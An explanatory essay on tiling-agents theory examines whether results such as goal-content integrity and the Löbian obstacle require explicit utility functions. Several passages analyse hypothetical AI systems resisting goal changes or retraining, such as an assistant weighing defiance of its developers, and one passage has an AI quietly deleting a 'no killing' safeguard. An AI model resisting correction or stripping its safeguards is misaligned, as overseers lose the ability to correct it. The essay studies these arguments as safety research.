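# Do tiling-agent results presuppose agents with explicit utility functions?

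## What a tiling agent is, and what having a utility function can mean

Tiling agents theory is a branch of AI safety research that asks when an agent that can rewrite itself, or build other agents, will keep its goals and safeguards through the change. In *Tiling agents theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky likens such agents to tiles repeating across a plane, since each one builds another very much like itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff started the subject in 2013 with a draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, about agents that act only on formal proofs. Löb's theorem caused problems for those agents because it limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability. Later work turned to agents that reason with probabilities. Much of it comes from Abram Demski, who in 2024 knew of nobody else from the earlier efforts still working on tiling (*Seeking Collaborators*).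 Demski has since published two papers, according to *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), and described early work towards another theorem in *Coherent Care* (February 2026).

These papers treat agents as mathematical objects with a goal written into the definition. Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which get their behaviour from training, and nobody writes a goal into them in that sense. People still apply the arguments to them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) motivates its theorems partly by the expectation that powerful AI systems will gain access to their own source code "or neural weights" and modify themselves. According to the mentoring programme MATS (*Abram Demski*), Demski hopes the research will eventually yield advice for engineering large language models. Such advice might apply to existing systems surveyed in *Trustworthy Recursive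 Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which are built around language models and make lasting changes to their own weights, prompts, memory and tools, and in some cases to the procedure that produces those changes.

A common worry is that tiling results hold only for agents with an explicit utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Demski shares a version of this worry, and suspects in *Seeking Collaborators* that one line of tiling research mainly covers AIs whose values are "entirely pinned down". The same post sketches an extension in which several sets of values coexist inside one agent, and compares it to shard theory, an account of values as learned dispositions. The worry is much more serious on some readings of "having a utility function" than on others.

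### Agents, successors and tiling

Here, an agent is anything that receives observations and picks actions. Its policy specifies the action it would take for every observation it might receive. Demski and colleagues count memory as part of the observation, so a policy can depend on everything the agent has recorded.

A parent is an agent that makes another agent or approves its making, and the successor is the agent that results. Self-modification counts as making a successor. For example, a program that runs a warehouse could overwrite its own file with a new version and restart, or it could install the new version on a second machine and shut itself down. Either way, the same new program ends up running the warehouse, and the old program has to decide beforehand whether the new one will run it well.

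Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reach this view from the fact that a physical agent is made of the same material as its surroundings, so its future self is one more part of the environment that its present actions affect. They see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same. Arbital's *Standard agent properties* likewise lists altering one's own computing hardware alongside constructing new agents, as actions open to such an agent. Demski and Garrabrant also mention a limit to the equivalence. A parent that builds a new agent from scratch has to get its goals into the successor somehow, whereas a parent that edits itself starts from something that already has them.

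The meaning of "tile" has shifted slightly. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) says that agents tile when they license the construction of successors similar to themselves. Demski and colleagues apply the word to properties instead, and say that a property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its successors. This definition suits trained systems better, because one can ask whether a property such as honesty tiles without asking whether the whole agent reproduces itself. It is also fairly weak, since even an agent that is indifferent between keeping and deleting a safeguard satisfies it. Any claim that a property tiles is also relative to a stated set of possible modifications, so an agent might decline every change in that set and still want one outside it.

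Demski and colleagues doubt that a desirable property will usually tile on its own. Suppose an agent keeps a safeguard because it correctly foresees the harm that would follow without it. The argument that the safeguard will tile then also depends on the agent's foresight. If the agent would trade accurate foresight for something else, a later version may drop the safeguard, so they typically study whole designs.

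Some designs probably fail the test. One is the quantilizer, a cautious agent that picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of a range of actions that people generally trust, rather than always taking the very best. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it has no special reason to preserve this procedure when it improves itself or builds new agents. An ordinary maximiser may well be among the successors that score in the top 1 per cent, and nothing in the procedure counts against picking it.

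### Goal predicates and utility functions

Suppose the warehouse program has ten orders to ship by noon and must choose between two successors. Successor A will certainly ship nine. Successor B has a 50% chance of shipping all ten and a 50% chance of shipping four.

The program's goal might be a goal predicate, a condition that an outcome either meets or fails. If the condition is that all ten orders ship by noon, successor A is certain to fail and B succeeds half the time, so a parent that maximizes the chance of meeting the condition picks B.

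Or the program might have a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Let the number be the count of orders shipped. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of these numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that action:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × u(outcome)

This comes to 9 for A and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 for B, so a parent that maximises expected utility picks A.

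An agent that may act only after proving that its goal predicate will be met can approve neither successor, because it cannot prove that either will ship all ten. An agent's criterion of action is the rule for when it may take an action, and the example shows that this criterion can matter as much as the goal. In all three cases, though, the parent judges the candidates by its own current goal, whatever goals they would have. The informal claim of goal-content integrity, that agents will tend to protect their final goals from change, starts from this observation.

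### Stored functions, as-if functions and dispositions

One common design for a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly includes a scoring function that gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Before each move, the program works through the possible continuations and chooses the move with the best score it can guarantee. The scoring function is a stored utility function, a component that assigns numbers to outcomes and that the program uses to choose its moves. A programmer can find it in the code and copy it into another program.

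A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* proposed using a program like this to test tiling. The experimenter would introduce a small flaw into the program's play without changing its objective, then see whether the flawed version would restore the original if it could edit itself. The proposal is easy to state because the objective stays in one place while the code around it changes.

If we run the perfect program on each of the 4,500 or so positions in which a player has to move and record its answers in a table, the table alone plays exactly as the program did. Every move in it secures the best available score, so the table has an as-if utility function, meaning a function that correctly describes its choices whether or not anything in the table computes it. The table doesn't assign scores to anything, and its moves don't even determine what the scores are, since 100, 0 and −1 would lead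 to the same play as 1, 0 and −1. The difference between the table and the program matters in practice when somebody wants to change the player. A programmer can make the program aim for draws by editing a line or two, but would have to rewrite entries throughout the table to get the same result.

A chat assistant built on a large language model does not closely resemble either one. Training has given it tendencies to follow instructions, to refuse certain requests, and to agree with the user, sometimes too readily. Each is a learned disposition, a tendency to act or evaluate in a certain way in certain contexts, and nobody wrote it down. When two of them conflict over a request, the assistant's response can depend on the wording. The table's moves all fit one ranking of outcomes, but the assistant's responses may not. The dispositions are also not neatly separated. Pu and colleagues cite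 findings that even benign further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, which suggests that safety behaviour is not isolated from the effects of other training.

This matters for tiling because, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, an agent that can't write out exactly what it wants will have difficulty guaranteeing that its successor helps with the goal. The tic-tac-toe program could give its successor its scoring function, but it is much less clear what the assistant would pass on.

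### How training sets a network's weights

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights. The training program gives the network an example, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The program then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and it adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this a huge number of times. Later stages of training often use a reward, which is high for answers that people or automatic checks rate well, but they also work by adjusting the weights. The loss and the reward are part of the training program, and the network need not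 contain a copy of either. After training, the network runs without them, using whatever weights happened to produce outputs that scored well.

Pu and colleagues have a compact way of writing this:

*h* = 𝒜(*B*, *E*)

Here *h* is the learned policy, *E* is the experience the system learns from, 𝒜 is the learning system, and *B* is everything that governs how it learns, including the training objective. The objective is an input to learning, and the policy is the output. The objective therefore specifies what training rewarded, which is good evidence about the resulting behaviour, but it is not itself a goal inside the network.

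A network may still contain a goal. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search through a rich enough space of possibilities can turn up something that is itself an optimiser, so training might produce a component that scores outcomes and uses the scores to choose actions. But it might not, and any such component would be an unlabelled pattern in the weights. Deployed systems also have some parts written in plain English. Pu and colleagues count prompts and memory as part of the policy where these shape how the system carries out its tasks. A prompt can state a goal, but how far the system acts on it still depends on the weights.

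### Four questions to ask of each result

These distinctions suggest a checklist for any argument, theorem or experiment about tiling:

1. Does the agent have to act on proofs?
2. Does its goal have to be stored in readable form?
3. Does one fixed ranking of outcomes have to govern all its choices?
4. Does the parent have to be able to inspect the successor, and if so, how closely?

The answers can vary independently. The tic-tac-toe table has a single ranking and no readable goal. A program that follows one written scoring rule on weekdays and another at weekends has readable goals but apparently no single ranking. Treating the day of the week as part of the outcome can restore a single ranking, but if that is always allowed, the requirement no longer rules anything out. An agent can store a utility function and weigh it by probabilities without proving anything. The Gödel machine, a theoretical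 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that Pu and colleagues cite as an account of self-revision, combines proofs with a stated goal. It rewrites its own software only after proving the rewrite useful under its current utility function.

A parent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do, as Demski remarks in *Seeking Collaborators*. But a parent usually wants a successor because the successor will be more capable, which makes such foresight unrealistic. Tiling researchers therefore adopt the Vingean principle, which requires that a parent be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a driving route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step. A parent that meets this requirement may still need to know a good deal about the successor, such as its source code or the rule by which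 it makes decisions. If the successor is a neural network, any program that has the file can read the weights, but working out from them what the network will tend to do is far harder.

For each item on the list, a proof may assume more than its conclusion needs. A mathematician may include a utility function in the definition of an agent to keep the algebra short, and the argument may still hold for anything that makes the same choices. But if the proof requires the agent to examine its own goal or its successor's, the theorem doesn't cover a system that merely behaves as if it had that goal.

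## The informal argument that agents will protect their goals

The claim that agents will protect their goals predates any theorem about tiling. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain drives, by which he meant tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these drives is to protect their utility functions from modification. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named this tendency goal-content integrity and gave a shorter version of the argument. An agent is more likely to act on its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them.

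Omohundro's usual example is a robot that values winning games of chess. In Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, someone tries to make the robot value checkers as well, and the robot resists because it would end up playing less chess. Suppose it expects to win 100 games of chess next year if nobody interferes, or 60 games of chess and 60 of checkers if its goal changes. The second future would be worth 120 points under the new goal, but the robot has to decide before the change, when it still has the old goal and that future is worth only 60.

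The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent ranks possible futures by the final goals it has now.
2. It foresees that its later goals will shape its later actions, and so expects its present goals to fare better if it keeps them.
3. It can influence which goals it will have.
4. Therefore it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals.

Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, because any intelligent agent routinely revises its subgoals. The chess robot, for example, should stop practising an opening once it learns that the opening loses.

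Replacing "its later goals" with "its successor's goals" gives an argument that a parent agent will want a successor that shares its goals. Bostrom notes that software that can copy itself or switch bodies may have little reason to care whether any particular copy survives, as long as something with its goals does. Omohundro adds that a system will usually still want to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's.

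The conclusion is only that the agent has *a* reason, and other reasons can outweigh it. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" partly because it suggests a felt urge, and points out that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to file their tax returns. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out a stronger version, in which an agent never takes an action that it can predict will alter its utility function. This version needs an agent "purely fixated" on maximising the function, which is a much bigger assumption than any of the three premises. Even the weaker version has a vague step. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it is to promote a goal, which here means explaining "fare better" in premise 2.

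### What the premises require of the agent

People often illustrate the argument with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to die and can see that he would kill after taking it. Knowing that he would be happy with his new outlook afterward doesn't change his decision.

In this story, Gandhi only has to disapprove of the killings now and expect the pill to lead to them. He does not need a proof or an explicit utility function. The argument's premises likewise concern what the agent expects, which can be a matter of probability, and they do not specify how the agent represents its goals. In the passage on goal-content integrity, Bostrom mentions a utility function only once, in a list of exceptions.

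Omohundro refers to utility functions throughout, but does not require an agent to start with one. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies the reasoning to systems built from neural nets, theorem provers or anything else, and allows that designers may at first leave the goals implicit in an algorithm. Omohundro then predicts that the system will work out what its goals are and represent them explicitly, because its future versions will also modify themselves and will need to know which goals to serve. The argument for goal protection does not depend on this prediction.

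The argument still requires something in the agent to compare futures, including futures in which the agent itself is different. The tic-tac-toe table from the previous section has an as-if utility function, but it has no entry for what to do when a programmer is about to rewrite it, so it will not resist. We can't predict how an agent would treat a change to itself from an as-if utility function that covers only its ordinary choices.

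The agent also needs some idea of which changes would alter its goals. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely because a modification that subtly shifted their goals could do damage forever, as judged by their current goals. A neural network might have little of this self-knowledge. Bostrom suggests that humans often let their values drift because we don't know precisely what they are. A trained system could likewise have a motive to protect its goals but no reliable way to do so.

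It is less clear whether the argument requires goals to stay the same. Premise 1 requires a ranking only at the moment of decision. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes someone playing a computer game at midnight who keeps deciding that ten more minutes are worth the lost sleep, and is still playing at sunrise. Earlier in the evening, the player preferred to go to bed on time and could have committed to stopping at midnight. The player's ranking changes during the night, but the argument still applies to the early evening, when the player can foresee the change and has a reason to guard against it.

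The same post compares this to a slower version of the Gandhi story, in which each pill makes Gandhi only slightly less reluctant to kill and comes with a large payment that he could give to charity. The first pill may well be a good deal by his current values, but he then judges the second by slightly laxer values, and so on. If he foresees the whole series, he can refuse at the start or fix a stopping point in advance. But if he considers one pill at a time, he can judge each by his values at the time and still end up a murderer. A system that revises itself in many small steps could lose a goal in the same way.

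Variation between contexts causes more trouble than variation over time. A chat assistant might put honesty above pleasing the user when it answers medical questions, but do the opposite when shown a poem. Suppose its developers ask it to comment on an edit that would make it more honest everywhere. It will approve the edit if the request reminds it of medicine and object if the request reminds it of poetry. The argument gives it a reason for either response, so we can't predict which disposition will survive. To predict that a goal will last, we have to assume that the agent's rankings agree at least when it is deciding about modifications. This is a weaker assumption than one fixed ranking for all its choices, but it is still a substantial one to make about a trained network.

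Finally, the goals have to concern the future. An assistant that cared only about its current reply would have no reason to care what it will want tomorrow.

### When an agent would change its goals anyway

Bostrom lists four kinds of case in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. Potential partners may refuse to deal with an agent unless they can see that it values keeping its promises for its own sake, so the agent may adopt that value. It may also change its goals to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about them. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. And it may delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to make a difference.

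Omohundro gives more examples, several of them about systems in a weak position. A system that has become very poor might accept payment from a marketer to promote the marketer's products. A defeated military system would rather accept new goals that keep some of its old ones than be destroyed. Criminal systems may agree to "rehabilitation" and adopt law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. Omohundro also credits Carl Shulman with an example in which an agent deters its rivals by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the agent itself, and then showing them that it has this desire.

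In most of these cases the agent still ranks futures by its present goals, as premise 1 requires, but premise 2 fails because the agent expects those goals to be better achieved if it modifies them. This could matter a lot in practice. If an AI system expects its developers to shut it down unless it accepts a modification, the reasoning behind goal-content integrity may favour accepting it.

The exceptions to the argument depend more on an explicit utility function than the argument itself does. Omohundro gives three in his talk and attributes all of them to a utility function being a physical object. The first is a deliberately strange agent that wants its stored utility function to equal zero for as long as possible, and the second concerns the space needed to store the function. Only the third, Shulman's deterrence case, obviously carries over to agents without a stored function, since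 people can also become vengeful and be known for it.

Bostrom's most awkward case is a person who decides to have a child while predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already have a final value of becoming someone who cares in this way, or may want the experience of being a parent, which brings the change of goals with it. Both explanations are plausible. But if we can always explain a voluntary change of goals by attributing another goal to the agent, no behaviour could count against the argument, so we need independent evidence that the extra goal was there.

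### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but deny that dropping it is a mistake. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom rely on means-rationality because they want their conclusions to apply to agents with almost any ends. Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal does not violate means-rationality, because the agent does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

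*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan and colleagues, includes an example that a commenter quotes in the paper's LessWrong discussion. A woman called Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines cake that a friend offers her. She doesn't go against her goal on Tuesday, because she no longer has it, and on Monday there was no cake to refuse. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never means-irrational.

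Many philosophers think that means-rationality forbids only a combination of attitudes: intending an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* says an agent can escape this combination by intending the means, giving up the belief, or dropping the end. An agent that drops the end is therefore coherent again.

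The obvious reply is that the agent makes the mistake earlier, when it decides to let the goal go. A critic in the LessWrong discussion makes this point with another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue, yet she is skipping a step necessary to paint it.

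Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply, which they call the delay objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational for an agent to make sure it will later lack the means to its end, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. They say that by the time the wall is left unfinished, painting it is no longer Marian's goal, so she never fails at a goal she has. The critic answers that an agent is means-irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it still has that goal when the failure occurs.

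The critic seems to be right, at least if Marian's goal is a blue wall. If she had thrown away her only brush on the first evening, everyone would agree that she had acted against her goal, and losing the goal has the same effect on the wall. The exception makes more sense if her goal is for the wall to be blue *provided she still cares about it*. People do have some goals like that. For example, someone who plans to see a film on Friday doesn't usually mind the prospect of losing interest by Thursday.

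Another commenter expresses the difference with two formulas. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and let *V*ₜ be the way the agent values states at that time, with *t*₀ as the time of decision. An agent could maximise either of these:

E[Σₜ *V*ₜ₀(*s*ₜ)]  or  E[Σₜ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)]

The first agent values the whole future by its present standards, while the second values each moment by the standards it will have then. If the chess robot is the first kind, it compares 100 with 60 and resists the checkers modification, but if it is the second kind, it compares 100 with 120 and welcomes the change. As the commenter points out, the second kind would do even better by giving itself a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formally study agents that differ in this way in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

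Southan finds it plausible that AI systems will have preferences of the first kind, but says that this is an additional assumption about what AIs will be like. It doesn't follow from instrumental rationality, and Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a thesis that would cover even very alien minds. This seems right, because Premise 1 requires the agent to rank futures by its present goals, *including the parts of those futures in which it no longer has them*. An agent could be perfectly good at choosing means without ranking futures this way.

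The assumption that Southan and colleagues identify has little to do with whether the agent stores a utility function. A program with a stored function could score later states with today's copy of the function or with whatever copy is in the file by then. Gandhi has no stored function, but he clearly judges later states by his present values. (His case may also persuade us for the wrong reasons. As Southan notes, someone who believes an act is wrong may have a reason not to become a person who does it, but the general argument has to cover agents with no moral beliefs.) It is an empirical question which kind of agent a trained network resembles, if it consistently resembles either.

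Two other pieces of work count somewhat against the timing problem, which assumes that an irrational agent must be irrational at some particular moment. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she is not irrational at any moment. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to work out what agents with randomly selected desires would do, and finds a bias towards choices that preserve those desires, as Bostrom conjectured. This bias is much weaker than the near-certainty that some presentations of the argument suggest, but it is more than Southan and colleagues' conclusion would lead us to expect.

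Even an agent of the first kind has only a limited motive to keep its goals. One of the LessWrong commenters imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone. It plans to obtain materials first and then make the paperclips. Suppose killing people in the second step would not produce more paperclips. Then the AI can delete the part about killing during the first step without making fewer paperclips, because it will act the same way regardless. The safeguard still tiles, since indifference is enough for that, but the AI may have deleted it before circumstances change in a way it didn't foresee.

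### Agents with several goals

Bostrom's thesis is about what helps an agent achieve "the agent's goal", in the singular. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the claim that AI systems will resist being shut down, objecting that an agent may have a rich set of goals and that what serves one of them need not serve the set. Staying switched on may help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting human preferences. Without assumptions about which goals the agent has and how much weight it gives each, we can't conclude that it is likely to preserve itself.

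The objection applies equally to goal preservation. Suppose an assistant wants to complete programming tasks and also wants to respect its developers' decisions about retraining. The developers propose retraining it to care less about programming, so that it would complete 70 tasks instead of 100. Resisting would save 30 tasks but would mean defying the developers. If the assistant considers defying them as bad as losing *w* tasks, it has an overall reason to resist only if *w* is less than 30. We can get the 30 by applying Bostrom's argument to the programming goal alone, but we can't get *w* that way.

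A defender of the argument can reply that premise 1 was always about everything the agent cares about. If "its final goals" means the whole set of goals with their current weights, then the agent has a reason to prevent changes that the set as a whole counts against. An assistant with a large *w* would accept the retraining, and would also have a reason to stop other people from tampering with its respect for the developers' decisions. (If the developers themselves wanted to remove that respect, the assistant would have reasons both to accept the change and to resist it.) On this reading, the argument is about whether the whole set survives, and it doesn't claim that each goal in the set will fare as well as possible.

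This is a good reply, but it assumes that *w* exists. Thorstad points out that anyone who moves from single goals to sets of goals has to specify how the agent balances conflicting goals, and this step reintroduces the assumption of one ranking. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), such arguments tend to treat an intelligent agent as a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas an agent with a conglomerate of values has to make trade-offs and compromises, or choose partly at random. If our assistant resists the retraining under one wording of the proposal and accepts it under another, there may be no single number that describes how it weighs the two goals.

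Omohundro would expect a powerful agent to resolve this itself. In the talk, he describes a robot that values both chess and checkers and has to decide how to weigh them. He argues that a self-improving system will remove such conflicts and end up with a single utility function, because agents with inconsistent preferences can waste resources or lose them to others. Even if consistency does require a single utility function, which is a large question of its own, the robot can't get one by protecting its current goals. If it has no settled view of how chess compares with checkers, it could become consistent by mostly valuing chess or by mostly valuing checkers. It would presumably defend whichever weighting it adopted, but its original goals don't determine which one it should adopt. Bostrom accepts that people with inconsistent goals may want to change some to make their goals consistent.

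An agent without settled weights on its goals can still reject a change that conflicts with all of them. Omohundro imagines an arsonist who tries to give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. If the agent also cares about libraries and the people who use them, it can refuse without knowing how much each of these matters. But retraining a language model to be more cautious usually serves some of its dispositions at the expense of others, so the argument doesn't determine whether the model would reject the change until someone specifies how much weight each disposition gets.

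## Theorems about agents that act only on proofs

The informal argument explains why a parent would want a successor that shares its goals, but not how the parent could establish that a particular candidate will pursue them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for agents that act only on formal proofs. In their main results, the agents have a goal predicate, *G*, and know exactly how their environment works, so they need neither probabilities nor a utility function. Even so, such an agent has great trouble approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

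### What the parent has to prove

A proof system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further sentences from them. Suppose the parent and the successor both use a proof system T, which includes ordinary arithmetic and a description of their environment. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so the arithmetic lets T express claims about what T itself proves. The formula □φ means "T proves φ".

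In one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's examples, the goal concerns two registers, which are places in a computer's memory that each hold a number. The numbers must have a sum of 8 and a product of 12. The parent could prove that 2 and 6 meet this condition and write them itself. But suppose it would rather build a successor that looks for a suitable pair, proves in T that the pair is suitable, and only then writes it. (The criterion of action also permits outcomes in which nothing important happens, so a successor that never finds a pair does no harm.)

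By reading the successor's program, the parent can prove the following for every action, where *b* is the statement that the successor takes that action:

*b* → □(*b* → *G*)

In other words, the successor takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves *G*. What the parent needs to prove is that the action really does achieve *G*:

*b* → *G*

To get from the first formula to the second, it needs a further premise:

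□(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*)

Here, trust amounts to this premise. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust between such agents as a formal proof that later agents' conclusions will be true.

For the registers, the parent would have to prove that if T proves a pair suitable, then the pair is suitable. The proof would have to cover 1 and 1, which the parent can easily prove unsuitable, so the parent could conclude that T never proves 1 and 1 suitable. Since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, the parent would have shown that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

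The parent could use an ordinary proof to verify a successor that simply added and multiplied the two numbers before writing them. The difficulty arises with a successor that will act on *any* proof in T. But a parent would want such a successor if it hoped for arguments it hadn't thought of itself.

### Löb's theorem

The argument about 1 and 1 works because T can refute the claim that they are suitable. Löb's theorem, from 1955, covers every sentence φ, whether or not T can refute it:

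If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", and T can prove this equivalence.

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then φ".
2. T also proves "T proves L", because checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can describe step by step.
3. From these two results, T proves φ.
4. T can reproduce the reasoning in steps 1 to 3, so it proves □L → □φ.
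5. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 4, this means that T proves □L → φ.
6. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. T therefore proves □L as well, and by step 5 it proves φ.

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction.

The theorem implies that the parent can prove that T's proofs about an action are correct only if it can already prove, without relying on the successor's proofs, that the successor will achieve *G* if it takes that action. A general proof covering all the successor's possible actions would require the parent to prove this for every action, including those that have no chance of achieving *G*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

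### Successors with weaker proof systems

A parent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be T, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. A parent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, because its axioms include the premise it needs, that whatever T₄ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₃. The sixth agent in the line uses T₀, and it can't approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₀ or anything stronger.

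Starting higher up only postpones this. A parent could use a system that contains the axioms of all the numbered systems, but it must choose one numbered system for its successor, and the countdown begins again from there. Ordinals extend counting far beyond the ordinary numbers, but no sequence of ordinals goes down forever. The agents can't vouch for each other in a circle either. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, point out that the first system in a circle could combine the consistency proofs to prove its own consistency.

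The agents also lose some ability with each step down. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually. Arithmetic proves this for any particular height of hydra, but it does not prove the general statement about all heights. If T₀ is arithmetic, T₁ does prove the general statement, because T₁ also assumes that whatever arithmetic proves is true. So a parent that uses T₁ can prove something about hydras that its successor, which uses T₀, cannot.

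### Which assumptions produce the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the obstacle to three principles they would like a self-modifying agent to satisfy together. The Vingean principle rules out relying on predictions of the successor's particular actions. The tiling principle requires the agent to be able to approve successors very similar to itself, which here includes using the same proof system. The naturalistic principle requires it to judge building or changing an agent by the same rule as any other action.

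The obstacle disappears if we drop any one of them. Without the Vingean principle, the parent could work through the successor's search in advance, see that it will write 2 and 6, and check those two numbers, though the parent would then hardly need the successor. Without the tiling principle, the parent could accept a successor with a weaker system.

Without the naturalistic principle, the agent could follow two rules. An ordinary action would need a proof that it achieves *G*. A change to the agent itself would need only a proof that the changed agent will still follow both rules. The agent can prove this by reading the new program, without showing that the changed agent's proofs are right.

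If the two are merged into one rule, on which an action is acceptable if it is safe *or* if T proves it acceptable, an agent following that rule would approve every action. The rule implies that an action is acceptable if T proves it acceptable, and T can prove this implication for each action. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves every action acceptable.

Keeping two separate rules has its own problems. Plugging in a new processor changes both the agent and the outside world, so it is unclear which rule applies. An agent that may not make a certain change to itself might also build a device that makes the change for it. Some people may still want the separation. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to each modification, and argues that progress in software verification and language models makes this worth revisiting.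 If the component that checks the proofs never changes, the obstacle need not arise, because no agent has to vouch for a new checker.

None of the three principles mentions a utility function. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a version of the obstacle in which the agent has no goal. A machine is permitted to perform an action once it has verified a particular sentence. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved the sentence. The machine can conclude that the sentence is provable, but not that it is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can conclude in advance that every line will be correct.

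This seems to settle part of the question, because the obstacle comes from the demand for proof and would affect any agent that made this demand, however the agent represented its values. A neural network with no readable goal would face it if the network required a formal proof before approving a successor. An agent with a stored utility function might avoid the obstacle by accepting a high probability instead of a proof.

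### What the parent has to know about the successor's goal

The positive results require more of the goal than the obstacle does. To approve a successor, the parent has to prove something about a program whose criterion for acting refers to *G*. So *G* has to be a sentence that both agents can write down, and the parent has to be able to find it in the successor's code. In terms of the earlier checklist, these results require a readable goal and a fairly detailed inspection of the successor, but they don't require the parent to predict what the successor will do.

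Yudkowsky and Herreshoff allow a successor to have aims beyond its parent's goal *G*, such as putting the smaller number in the first register. The parent can approve the successor's actions because every one of them still achieves *G*. The successor may also drop the extra aim from the agent it builds, as long as *G* remains. The formalism therefore allows agents with many values, including values that appear and disappear over the generations, provided that none can ever override *G*. This is a strict condition for a trained network, where it may be hard to find any disposition that never gives way to another.

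Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also warn that "hard-wiring" a goal does not fix how the rest of the system interprets it. Suppose the warehouse program from the first section has a write-protected line requiring all orders to ship by noon, and another part of the program determines when an order counts as shipped. If a later version counts an order as shipped once it has printed the label, the program pursues a different goal even though the protected line is unchanged. So even a stored utility function is only part of what has to survive, and a parent that checked only that part could approve a successor with different aims.

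Sensors cause a related problem, because they will give the successor information that the parent lacks. The parent could check the successor's behaviour under every combination of readings, but the work grows quickly, as twenty on-off sensors have more than a million combinations. The alternative is to prove in general that whatever the successor concludes about the world from accurate readings is true. To state this, the parent has to match the successor's internal sentences with the facts they describe. It also needs set theory, and its own parent needs a stronger set theory, which brings back the countdown. A logic-based successor has internal sentences to match, but for a neural network we would first have to work out what plays that role.

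### The expected-utility version

A utility function does appear near the end of the 2013 paper, in an extension to agents that may take an action if its expected utility reaches some threshold. The extension is much weaker than the rest of the paper. New information can't invalidate a valid proof, but it can easily change an expected value.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate this with a coin. Suppose an agent may accept a bet only if it is worth at least $20 on average, and a bet on a fair coin pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. Before the agent knows how the coin landed, the bet is worth 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30, so the agent may accept. If it learns that the coin landed tails, the bet is worth only $10 and the agent has to refuse.

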